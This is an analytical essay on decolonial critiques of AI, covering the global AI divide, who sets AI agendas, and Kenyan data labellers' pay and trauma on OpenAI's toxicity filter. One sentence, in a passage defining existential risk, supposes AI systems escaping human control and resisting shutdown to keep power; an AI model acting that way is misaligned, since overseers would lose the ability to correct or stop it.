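# Decolonial and AI ethics scholars on the AI divide and who sets the AI agenda

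## The AI divide and the power to set the agenda

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills, use of AI, income from AI and influence over its rules. People who study the divide largely agree that poorer countries trail in nearly all of these areas, but they disagree about what kind of problem it is. One group of scholars and reporters argues that AI repeats colonial patterns. They say the Global South, meaning the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, supplies data, cheap labour and populations to test systems on, while rich countries and their companies take the gains and decide which problems AI should address. If they are right, faster internet and cheaper chatbots would fix only part of the problem.

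The argument has two main statements. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) asked AI researchers to examine whose interests their work serves, to learn from communities that experts usually lecture, and to design systems with the people who will live with them. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were then at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. Abeba Birhane was a doctoral student in Dublin when she published *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which ends with a vision of AI based on what local communities need. She is now an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin, where she founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab, and she has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Some of the best-known evidence about labour comes from Billy Perrigo,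 a London correspondent for TIME who has reported on data workers in Kenya.

### Measuring the divide

Computing power for AI is very unevenly spread. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These clusters are banks of linked chips on which companies train and run their models. The rest of the world includes France and Japan as well as Malawi, so the gap is more between two countries and everyone else than between rich and poor.

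The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) groups countries by income. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, where many firms rent space in one building. Upper-middle-income countries, which then included China, had 18%, lower-middle-income countries had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. That capacity serves all kinds of computing, not only AI.

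Both figures measure where the machines are, which is a poor guide to who can use or control them. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) point out in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that computing power trades easily across borders, so a country with no data centres can still use AI. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value, so a data centre on a country's own soil may still be subject to American law.

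The best recent count of the data divide is by language. For *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, for resources in 6,003 languages. They found no models for 2,171 of them. Speaker numbers explain only part of the pattern. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers but only 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers in West and Central Africa.

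A model on Hugging Face shows that someone made an effort, but not whether the model works. Quality can be dreadful. The United Nations panel cites machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The gaps also don't follow a simple North-South line. Occhini and colleagues found clusters of languages without models in California and Queensland, while Finland's small Saami languages do well, which they attribute to European Union support for minority languages. Decolonial scholars would be unlikely to treat California and Queensland as counterexamples, since the neglected languages there are largely those of Indigenous peoples whom settlers displaced. But counting models doesn't show who collected the data or whether the speakers had any say, which is what these scholars care about most.

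Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. This figure covers only one product, which has little presence in China, and excludes people who are offline. The World Bank estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries, so the ratio per person, rather than per internet user, is roughly 170. One reason for the gap is that a modest monthly data package in poorer countries costs more than 15% of the average person's budget. Another is that fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66% in high-income countries.

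Nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP). This is compatible with the earlier figure because most of humanity lives in developing countries, so even a low rate of use there adds up to many users. Middle-income countries also raise the total. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam led a group that produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. In some rich economies two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries use is still close to 5%. Treating "the Global South" as one bloc hides the gap between its middle-income and low-income countries.

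Income from AI is the hardest part of the divide to measure, and the usable figures are proxies. The World Bank reports that high-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, have 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital funding. Because venture capital is investment in young companies, it reveals little about who earns money from AI. It misses both the profits of established giants and the wages of people who label data. The United Nations panel uses a somewhat better proxy, the sales of five AI companies, which reached an annual rate of $73 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, accounted for $72 billion of that. But sales are not profits, and the total does not show which countries the paying customers live in. The claim that rich countries take the gains is therefore plausible, but it rests on weaker data than the claim that they own the machines.

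*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the United Nations advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. The figure of 118 is the one usually cited for influence over the rules. The UN panel describes it as the number of countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance, which is a broader claim than the count supports. The count excluded UN meetings by design, and according to Brookings all 193 member states had a seat at the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026.

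Membership in governance initiatives is a weak measure of power. Png (2022) described a "paradox of participation", which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes as people from the Global South getting a formal place in these initiatives but no part in setting priorities or allocating resources. Many of the important decisions are also made by private firms rather than governments. These firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel, and they decide what training data and safeguards to use and who gets access.

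### Access and influence

Most of these measurements show who has access to machines, a connection, and a model that works in their own language. Anyone who sees the divide mainly as a lack of access will want more AI in poorer countries soon. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, leans towards this view. UN Geneva (2025) reported that UNCTAD advised developing countries to invest in infrastructure, data and skills, and proposed a shared global facility to give every country computing power and AI tools.

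A separate complaint is that the Global South has too little say in what AI is for, what standards it must meet and where it should not be used. Mohamed and colleagues borrow advice from the science scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who tell readers to watch who sits at the table and whose concerns get pushed aside. Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UNDP's work in Asia and the Pacific, similarly described a gap between "those shaping AI and those being shaped by it" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

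A country could gain access to AI without gaining the power to set its agenda. Suppose a government signs a contract that puts a foreign chatbot in every school. Use rises, and the children might learn more, but the company abroad still decides what the chatbot will refuse to discuss, which languages get attention and when the price goes up. The United Nations panel warns more generally that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise treats the limits on countries' ability to shape standards as a problem beyond access. Conversely, a country where one person in twenty uses AI can win a real vote on international rules and still have few clinics or schools that use it.

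Widening access to AI can conflict with gaining influence over it. Birhane argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that imported Western systems hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software. On this view, more access of the usual kind further weakens African influence over AI. Usage statistics cannot settle this causal claim, because they do not show what local firms would have built without the imports. There is also a fair case for wider access. Mahler and colleagues recommend "small AI", light applications that run on an ordinary phone, such as a tool that recognises a crop disease from a photograph. A farmer who saves a harvest with such a tool benefits even if it was developed abroad.

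Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ease the conflict somewhat because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. But the United Nations panel also notes that users can weaken or remove the safeguards and the developer cannot step in. A downloaded model also still reflects its makers' choices about which data to train on.

The European Union is a centre of power in AI rule-making alongside the United States. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe dependence on foreign systems as a contemporary form of technological colonialism. They also worry that EU rules tend to spread abroad, so that countries with different needs and much weaker enforcement end up conforming to them. But they see countries developing their own policies too. By July 2025, 13 African countries had published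 AI strategies or draft policies.

### What agenda-setting means

Agenda-setting is the power to decide which problems people discuss, study and fund, as distinct from the power to decide how to solve them. Occhini and colleagues give an example from May 2013, when Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a fictional language from a television series. Somali, Cantonese and Igbo, which have tens of millions of speakers between them, had no machine translation at the time. Nobody had to argue that Igbo speakers mattered less, because the people who chose the projects already had Klingon in mind.

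Governments also set AI agendas, and their priorities differ. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy has four main categories of risk. One is environmental harm, including electronic waste and data centres' water use, and another is risk to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and has no category for either.

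Before the UN's scientific panel published anything, the South Centre (2026), a think tank run by developing countries, released a paper on the priorities it wanted the panel to take up, including how countries share AI's benefits. The World Internet Conference (2026) complained that developed nations dominate agenda-setting and leave most developing countries as "rule-takers". The conference has its headquarters in Beijing, and China is one of the two countries whose companies build almost all the leading models, so it has its own reasons for pressing the point. But concern about concentrated power extends beyond rivals of the West and decolonial scholars. The ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI and co-chair of the UN panel, said commercial and geopolitical interests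 largely dictate the speed and direction of AI.

The sharpest argument over the agenda concerns frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of control. Someone with little training might use such a system to find an unknown flaw in a power grid's software and shut the grid down. AI can already find unknown flaws. The United Nations panel describes a model that found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and could let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

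Existential risk is the narrower term, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if AI systems escaped human control, resisted every attempt to shut them down and kept power permanently. A long blackout could kill thousands of people, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe because the country would recover. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a critic is objecting to, since someone can think extinction by AI is far-fetched and still want the power grid protected.

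In 2020, Mohamed and colleagues discussed the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017 that covered autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. They called both issues critical, but objected that the drafters did not recognise that risks to peace and security affect conflict zones in developing countries first, and did not ask whose values the principles represented.

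## What makes AI colonial: two accounts and their critics

The complaint about the Asilomar principles comes from a broader theory that distinguishes colonialism from coloniality. Mohamed and colleagues use "colonialism" to mean seizing territory, exploiting its land and labour, and directly controlling how its people live. Coloniality means the patterns of power that colonial rule set up and that outlast it. British colonialism in Kenya ended in 1963, but if Kenyan courts still work in English, or foreign buyers still set the price of Kenyan tea, those could be examples of coloniality.

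The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who developed the idea, saw this power at work in four areas: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. AI researchers are most directly involved in the area of knowledge, since they decide what goes into a dataset and what counts as a right answer.

Mohamed and colleagues also borrow the terms metropole and periphery. A metropole is the centre that holds power and sets norms, as London did for its empire, and the periphery is the places that depend on it. They suggest that today's technology corporations are metropoles too, with ordinary consumers at the periphery. This stretches the terms a good deal, because it puts a shopper in Manchester on the periphery along with a farmer in Malawi.

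### Three forms of algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed, Png and Isaac use "algorithmic coloniality" to mean coloniality that works through algorithms and the institutions around them. They divide it into three forms and look for these at five "sites", kinds of activity where they think a present inequality has colonial roots.

In algorithmic oppression, automated systems keep one social group below another. The paper's examples include decision systems such as predictive policing in New Delhi and Kenya's biometric identity scheme. Its clearest example is an American hospital algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm selected Black patients less often, even though it wasn't programmed to consider race.

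Algorithmic exploitation means that the industries around AI take unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. It happens at two sites, paid data labelling and beta-testing (trying early versions of software on real users). Beta-testing can turn into ethics dumping, where a company moves research or testing to a place with weaker protections because the work would be illegal or contested at home. The paper's examples include a child-welfare algorithm in New Zealand that initially targeted Māori families, and policing software that the American company Palantir ran in New Orleans without public approval. Both happened in rich countries, so the theory is not only about the global North exploiting the South.

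Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in a few hands at the expense of the majority. It occurs in national policy and AI governance because richer countries write most of the norms. It also occurs in international development, where "AI for Good" projects often start by assuming that a poor community needs an algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues want the community to help design the system.

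### What a laboratory would do differently

The paper ends with three tactics. One is critical technical practice, a term from the AI researcher Philip Agre, which means questioning a system's assumptions while building it. Laboratories often leave ethics to a separate assessment. Under this tactic, the engineers on the hospital algorithm would have asked early on why spending should stand in for sickness, and who would lose if it did. The tactic would also change safety research, which tries to close the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues want safety researchers to ask, too, who gets to decide what the system is for.

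Reverse tutelage means that experts learn from people they usually teach. The paper describes a tool that scores how toxic online comments are. Users affected by it exposed its failings, and later releases improved. A laboratory could make this kind of learning routine by documenting what each dataset leaves out, or by convening citizens' juries. The paper acknowledges that critical theory may not have inspired such methods. A laboratory can therefore adopt them without accepting any claim about colonial history. This makes the methods easier to promote, but their success would not confirm the theory.

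The last tactic, the renewal of "affective and political communities", is the vaguest. Developers and users would deal with each other as allies instead of benefactors and beneficiaries. In practice, a laboratory might support grassroots groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning community, and give people who live with a system ways to contest it, get redress or have it withdrawn. A company would give up more control under this tactic than under the other two, since outsiders could overrule its decisions about its own product.

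### Corporations in place of states

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane starts with who holds power. She describes traditional colonialism as mostly the work of governments, which relied on force. She uses her own term, "algorithmic colonialism", for corporate control of a society through imported digital systems and infrastructure. She thinks both pursue wealth by controlling how people communicate, and she acknowledges that the line between companies and states is fuzzy.

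She first argues that imported systems do not fit local conditions. She cites a comparison of breast cancer detection which found that mammograms do little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available, so physical examination serves them better. Because this example concerns medical practice rather than software, it supports her point only by analogy. Her second argument, that imports crowd out local products, rests largely on a statistic about Nigeria.

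The third charge is that companies treat people as raw material. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was using computer vision, population data and satellite images to make a population density map of most of Africa. The company said the map would help humanitarian work and people without internet access. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to say where Africans live, and she likens this to the colonial claim to know what these people need. She does not report that the map harmed anyone. Her complaint is about permission and authority, so the relevant evidence would be whether Facebook consulted African governments or statisticians, and whether its map displaced theirs.

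Birhane's more concrete example is digital lending. Lending apps collect borrowers' browsing history, likes and locations and use them to judge who will repay. Branch and Tala, two of the most prominent in Kenya, had their headquarters in California. She argues that such lenders profit by keeping poor people in permanent debt and damage older local ways of borrowing based on mutual trust.

Birhane says she objects to a business model through which large companies impose their values and stifle alternatives. She does not reject AI, or even AI from the West. She praises a system that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to detect early disease in cassava, and she wants better data on gender inequality in Ethiopia.

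### Continuity and resemblance

The two papers overlap a lot, but their central claims differ. Mohamed and colleagues mainly argue that colonial rule shaped the institutions AI companies now work through, while Birhane mainly argues that what these companies do now resembles what colonisers did.

A claim of continuity needs a causal path from the past to the present. The 2020 paper cites economic research that ties colonial activity to present inequality, and it notes that many data workers live in former colonies. Where data workers live is weak evidence by itself, because most poor countries are former colonies. A better test would compare former colonies with equally poor countries that have little colonial history, such as Nepal, or Ethiopia, which Italy occupied only from 1936 to 1941. If companies behave the same way in both groups, poverty and weak regulation explain their conduct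 better than colonial history does, though colonial history might still explain much of the poverty.

A claim of resemblance doesn't need any of this. An American company can act like a coloniser in Kenya even though Britain was the colonial power there. But resemblances are easy to find between any two unequal arrangements, so the differences matter too. For example, Kenyans can delete a lending app, but they could not opt out of the hut tax under British rule.

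Birhane's contrast between states and corporations is also not clear-cut, because companies ran some colonies. In *Colonialismo de datos*, Couldry and Mejías (2026) describe how the British South Africa Company laid telegraph wires in the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe. King Lobengula's advisers distrusted the wires. In 1893 the company went to war with the Ndebele, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing the copper, and the telegraph later helped to coordinate troops. By 1930 European immigrants, 5% of the population, held about half of the land. This history strengthens Birhane's point about infrastructure, but the modern cases involve neither an army nor the seizure of half a country's land.

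### Hard cases

According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in two former British colonies, during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection there was weak, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. This looks like the best case for continuity with colonialism, but the dates only partly fit. The Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election were both in 2016, so Nigeria's election could have been a rehearsal for them, but Kenya's could not. Weak law is also enough to explain the choice of countries, regardless of who once ruled them. Mohamed and colleagues also observe that the company's conduct became an international scandal only when it affected Western democracies, which is evidence about whose problems get on the agenda, whatever the order of the elections.

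Vumacam, a South African company, runs a network of surveillance cameras in Johannesburg and uses AI to flag unusual behaviour. Birhane compares it to the passbooks that the apartheid state used to control where Black people went. Vumacam is a local firm, so it supports an argument about Western monopolies much less well than one about coloniality, which concerns racial hierarchies that outlast the regime that built them. Birhane reports that the people the software flags are mostly Black, and most often manual workers. But roughly four in five South Africans are Black, so the raw count proves little. A better test would be whether the system flags Black people more often than white people doing the same thing in the same street.

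The Harare case poses a different problem for the argument, because Zimbabwe's face recognition technology came from China, which never colonised Zimbabwe, and the Zimbabwean government was the customer. Neither account explains this well in its strict form. Birhane's could accommodate it by dropping the word "Western", since a country can depend on a foreign supplier that isn't American. Mohamed and colleagues quote a prediction that developing countries will become economic dependents of either China or the United States, but that is a claim about future dependence, and a Chinese supplier does not continue anything that Britain began.

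### Nigeria's software and Kenya's mobile money

Birhane writes that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses. She cites an advocacy page, Knowledge Commons Brasil's *Digital Colonialism & the Internet as a Tool of Cultural Hegemony*, whose footnote leads to a blog that credits a 2012 UNCTAD report. The Guardian (Nigeria) attributes a different figure to UNCTAD, which is that 95% of Nigerian software companies, rather than software, depend on supporting imported packages for their income. The 90% figure is best treated as unconfirmed, and it was already old when Birhane used it.

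Nigeria clearly depends heavily on imported software, however. Soriyan and Heeks, in *A Profile of Nigeria's Software Industry*, surveyed an industry of more than 100 firms and found that most of the work was installing, customising and teaching imported packages. They saw signs that local software writing was declining. Nigeria's technology acquisition office put the cost of foreign software at about $1 billion a year, according to BusinessDay.

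It is harder to say whether imports caused the weakness of local firms. A Nigerian policy text published by ICT Policy Africa says that over-reliance on imports has limited the country's capacity, which is close to Birhane's view, but it also mentions high production costs and scarce expertise. People in the industry told BusinessDay that Nigerian companies doubt the quality of local software and avoid it. These explanations can all be true and reinforce each other, since firms without customers get little practice.

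The evidence on digital finance is better and more contested. M-Pesa, a service of the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, lets people store and send money with a basic phone. In *Science* in 2016, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents nearby with households that gained few. They estimated that the service lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty and helped 185,000 women move into business or retail work. In a 2019 reply in the *Review of African Political Economy*, Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that the study overlooked businesses that failed, traders who lost customers to newcomers, rising debt, and profits that went to foreign shareholders.

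The objection about displaced traders is serious, because a new stall that takes its customers from the stall next door adds little. It is weaker against the poverty estimate, which came from surveys of households in general and so should have included some of the displaced traders too. The objection about profits doesn't contradict the estimate, since a service can reduce poverty and also enrich investors abroad. The study also doesn't show that the lending apps are harmless, because sending money to a sick relative is different from borrowing at high cost. Birhane's sources on this subject include Bateman and Loubere, so their reply adds little independent support for her position. She would need figures on fees, default and repeat borrowing to show that digital credit traps people.

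Safaricom's ownership also complicates her account. She reports that in 2020 the British company Vodafone controlled 40% of the shares, the Kenyan government owned 35%, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held the rest. She also reports that a 2019 profit of $620 million went into dividends. If these were paid in proportion to shareholdings, the Kenyan state received about $217 million. Most of the money still went to other shareholders, but as a part-owner the government had a reason to treat the company leniently.

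### Binaries, agency and metaphor

Historians object that real empires did not divide neatly into rulers and victims. Mohamed and colleagues agree, warning that metropole and periphery can become a fixed division between "West and the rest". They propose to correct for this with other methods, such as Edward Said's practice of reading the histories of coloniser and colonised together. Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, takes the objection further in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He argues that empires ruled through local middlemen, or compradors, and traded as well as plundered. He adds that more than half of Americans have a financial interest in technology companies, often through a pension, so many users profit from the firms that harvest their data. This is a strong argument against the idea that all users everywhere are a colonised people, but a much weaker one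 against Birhane, since few Kenyan borrowers have American pension funds. The idea of the comprador does, however, describe the Kenyan treasury's position in Safaricom rather well.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a different objection in his 2022 book *Against Decolonisation*. He accepts decolonisation in its original sense of political independence, but thinks the habit of tracing everything in Africa back to colonialism denies Africans credit and responsibility for what they have done since. He argues that Africans took up ideas such as democracy and made them their own, so a European origin is no reason to discard them. His criticism applies most strongly to the strand of decolonial thought that rejects imitation of the West altogether. Mohamed and colleagues describe that strand as one of several, and Birhane explicitly accepts Western technology that suits local needs. Still, her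 phrase "the AI invasion of Africa" understates the role of the ministers who invited the technology in.

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI expert who has served on the UN's advisory body, holds both views. In January 2024 he warned of a new colonisation if foreign companies kept using African data without involving local people (UN News, *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, 2024). In September 2026 he told Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026) that colonial powers had controlled resources, knowledge and the terms on which people traded, and that he saw the same in African AI. Two months later, at a meeting in Dakar, he criticised African governments. *L'Afrique a baissé les bras, mais elle n'a pas fermé la bouche* (Ka, 2026) reports him saying that Africa had given up on digital sovereignty but still talked about it. He said few states had used national or regional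 software to digitise their services, although the skills exist, mainly because officials did not trust African products. He wants African countries to build infrastructure together, as European countries worked together to compete with American aircraft makers.

In their 2012 article *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, the education scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving land back to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other kinds of reform lets settlers feel better while they keep the land. Mohamed and colleagues say they mean structural decolonisation, the undoing of colonial patterns in economics, language and thought, and not the territorial kind. This clarifies their usage but doesn't answer Tuck and Yang, who object to extending the word in this way. The same objection would fairly apply to a laboratory that publishes better dataset documentation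 and calls it decolonisation.

Slobodian worries that colonial language stirs people up but explains little that the word "capitalism" does not. This objection is most serious for Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the scholars who retold the telegraph story. Their theory of data colonialism describes "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life" through digital data (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reply that the term is "more than a compelling metaphor". They reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of elites, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. As evidence, they cite the use of almost all creative work to train language models, and the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes. They agree with Slobodian that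 capitalism still orders the world, and say they are tracing how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage.

The two principles are too broad, since they would also count a nineteenth-century oil monopoly with effective publicity as colonial. Data also differs from land. When a company copies a novel or a browsing history, the owner still has it, whereas the Ndebele lost their farms. The comparison is closer when AI companies use water, land and workers' hours, which only one party can have at a time.

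## Data labelling in Kenya and the charge of exploitation

Workers' hours are also the easiest part of the colonial argument to check, because there are contracts and payslips. Most of the evidence concerns Sama, a San Francisco company that hired people in Nairobi for data labelling, or tagging text, images or video so that developers can train AI systems on it. Sama also moderated content for Facebook, reviewing what users posted. It marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

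### When both sides gain

*Exploitation* (2001), by Wertheimer and Zwolinski, defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, where both sides gain but the terms are unfair. For example, a driver stuck in a snowstorm who pays $2,000 for a tow is better off than if no truck had come, yet most people would say the tow company exploited him. The fact that Kenyans were glad of the jobs therefore doesn't alone refute the charge against Sama and its clients, and low pay doesn't prove it without some standard of what would have been fair.

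Philosophers disagree about what makes a deal exploitative. One standard is whether the price is far from the usual one. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, instead defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. In his view, this isn't wrong by definition, though we think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. The two standards can give different answers about a data labeller in Nairobi who earns the usual local wage but accepts it only because there is little other work. More than four in five Kenyan workers had informal jobs in 2018, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*.

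The colonial version of the charge requires three premises: the work was badly paid and harmful, the gains were split unfairly, and the unfairness comes from colonial history. Mohamed and colleagues need all three because they treat algorithmic exploitation as a form of coloniality. Someone who rejects the third premise can still think the workers deserved better.

### What TIME found

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. He had hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and had interviewed four workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

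OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on text scraped from the internet and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. OpenAI planned to train a second system on labelled examples of abuse to filter out such text before users saw it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers, in three teams, read and labelled them.

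The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Their hourly pay after tax was between $1.32 and $1.44, depending on whether they hit their targets. The senior workers who checked the labels could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. If that figure is before tax, as minimum wages usually are, comparing it with after-tax pay makes Sama's pay look somewhat worse than it was.

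Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. By TIME's account, junior workers could not earn even $1.46, so the two accounts can't both be right. TIME's figures are more credible because TIME had the payslips and Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range.

The workload is harder to establish because the workers and the company gave different figures. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. The workers' figures work out to one passage every two to four minutes, compared with about every eight minutes by Sama's figure. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

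All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to counselling but described the sessions as rare and unhelpful, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Four workers out of three dozen are too few to show how common the harm was, but nobody disputes what the passages contained, and Sama paid workers extra to read them.

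OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that exposure to explicit content would be limited and that workers could refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI did not say in this reply whether anyone there had checked.

### Who got the money

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Workers took home between 11% and 16% of that according to TIME's figures, or between 12% and 30% according to Sama's.

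These percentages don't show whether Sama kept an unfair share of the fee. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders' pay, and workers' take-home pay is counted after tax. Judging Sama's share would require knowing its profit on the contract, which neither side has given. The fee also doesn't measure what OpenAI gained. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and by January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion. But the filter was only one part of ChatGPT, and nobody has worked out how much of that value depended on it.

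Doubling a junior worker's take-home pay would have added $1.32 an hour, or about 11% of the fee before any extra tax. Even if junior workers had done every hour in the contracts, the total would have been about $21,000. OpenAI could easily have afforded this, and it needed the work. That alone doesn't mean it owed the labellers more, since it could presumably have doubled its cleaners' wages too. But the labellers have a stronger claim than the cleaners because they risked lasting psychological harm so that users wouldn't have to see such text. On balance the split looks unfair, although this is a moral judgement that rests only partly on the payslips.

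### When the work stopped

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. It delivered 1,400, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said it never wanted such images and did not open them, and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Four employees said managers attributed the cancellation instead to an article TIME had just published about Sama's Facebook moderators.

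The labellers no longer had to read about child abuse, but most moved to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had been nearly 30% of a junior worker's basic pay and bonus combined. One worker recalled telling managers that "it was a way to provide for our families".

This is a problem for critics of the contract. If OpenAI had never hired anyone in Nairobi, nobody would have accused it of exploiting Kenyans, and these workers would have been poorer. It seems odd that offering people something they prefer to the alternative could be wrong when offering them nothing would have been fine. The usual answer is that an employer who makes a deal has a duty to make its terms fair. A tow company has no duty to patrol the roads in a snowstorm, but if it turns up, it shouldn't charge a stranded driver $2,000. The worker's remark is therefore good evidence that the job was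 better than the alternatives, but fairly weak evidence that its terms were fair. It also suggests that cancelling a bad contract can be a poor way to help the people who work under it.

### A randomised trial of Sama's jobs

The best evidence on whether Sama's jobs left people better off is a randomised trial. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people from poor parts of the city who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital work. They randomly assigned 286 to the course alone, 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama, and 281 to neither. Interviewers phoned everyone about 16 months later and again about two and a half years after the start.

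By the last survey, people with a referral earned 37% more on average than those who got nothing, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Women gained more than men (60% against 26%). The course alone produced no clear benefit, so the gains came from the jobs. Only about half of those with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the effect of getting a job there was larger than 37%.

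People with a referral also worked 22% more hours, though, so they earned only about 12% more per hour, a rough estimate from dividing average earnings by average hours. Sama's main benefit therefore seems to have been steady work, with somewhat better pay.

Atkin and colleagues call the wage generous, but much of their disagreement with TIME is about which of Kenya's minimum wages to compare it with. They put average pay at $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. A typical month was 22 nine-hour shifts, so this pay works out to $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum wage for a receptionist, which TIME used as its comparison.

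The trial also casts doubt on Sama's claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, which Vota (2026) questions in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. In the trial, average earnings among people who got neither the course nor the referral rose 3.6-fold, from 3,686 to 13,440 shillings a month. People tend to apply for training when they are out of work, so their incomes would mostly have recovered anyway. The 37% figure is therefore more reliable than the fourfold one.

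Sama was a partner in the study, but the random assignment makes the main result hard to dismiss. The bigger limitation is that participants did tasks such as tagging images for clients like Google and Walmart, and the last interviews took place in 2020, before OpenAI's contracts. Participants rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale, but the surveys did not measure trauma. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the claim that ordinary labelling jobs at Sama left people poorer. It did not test whether reading about child abuse all day harms people, or whether clients in California kept too much of the gains.

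### What later surveys add

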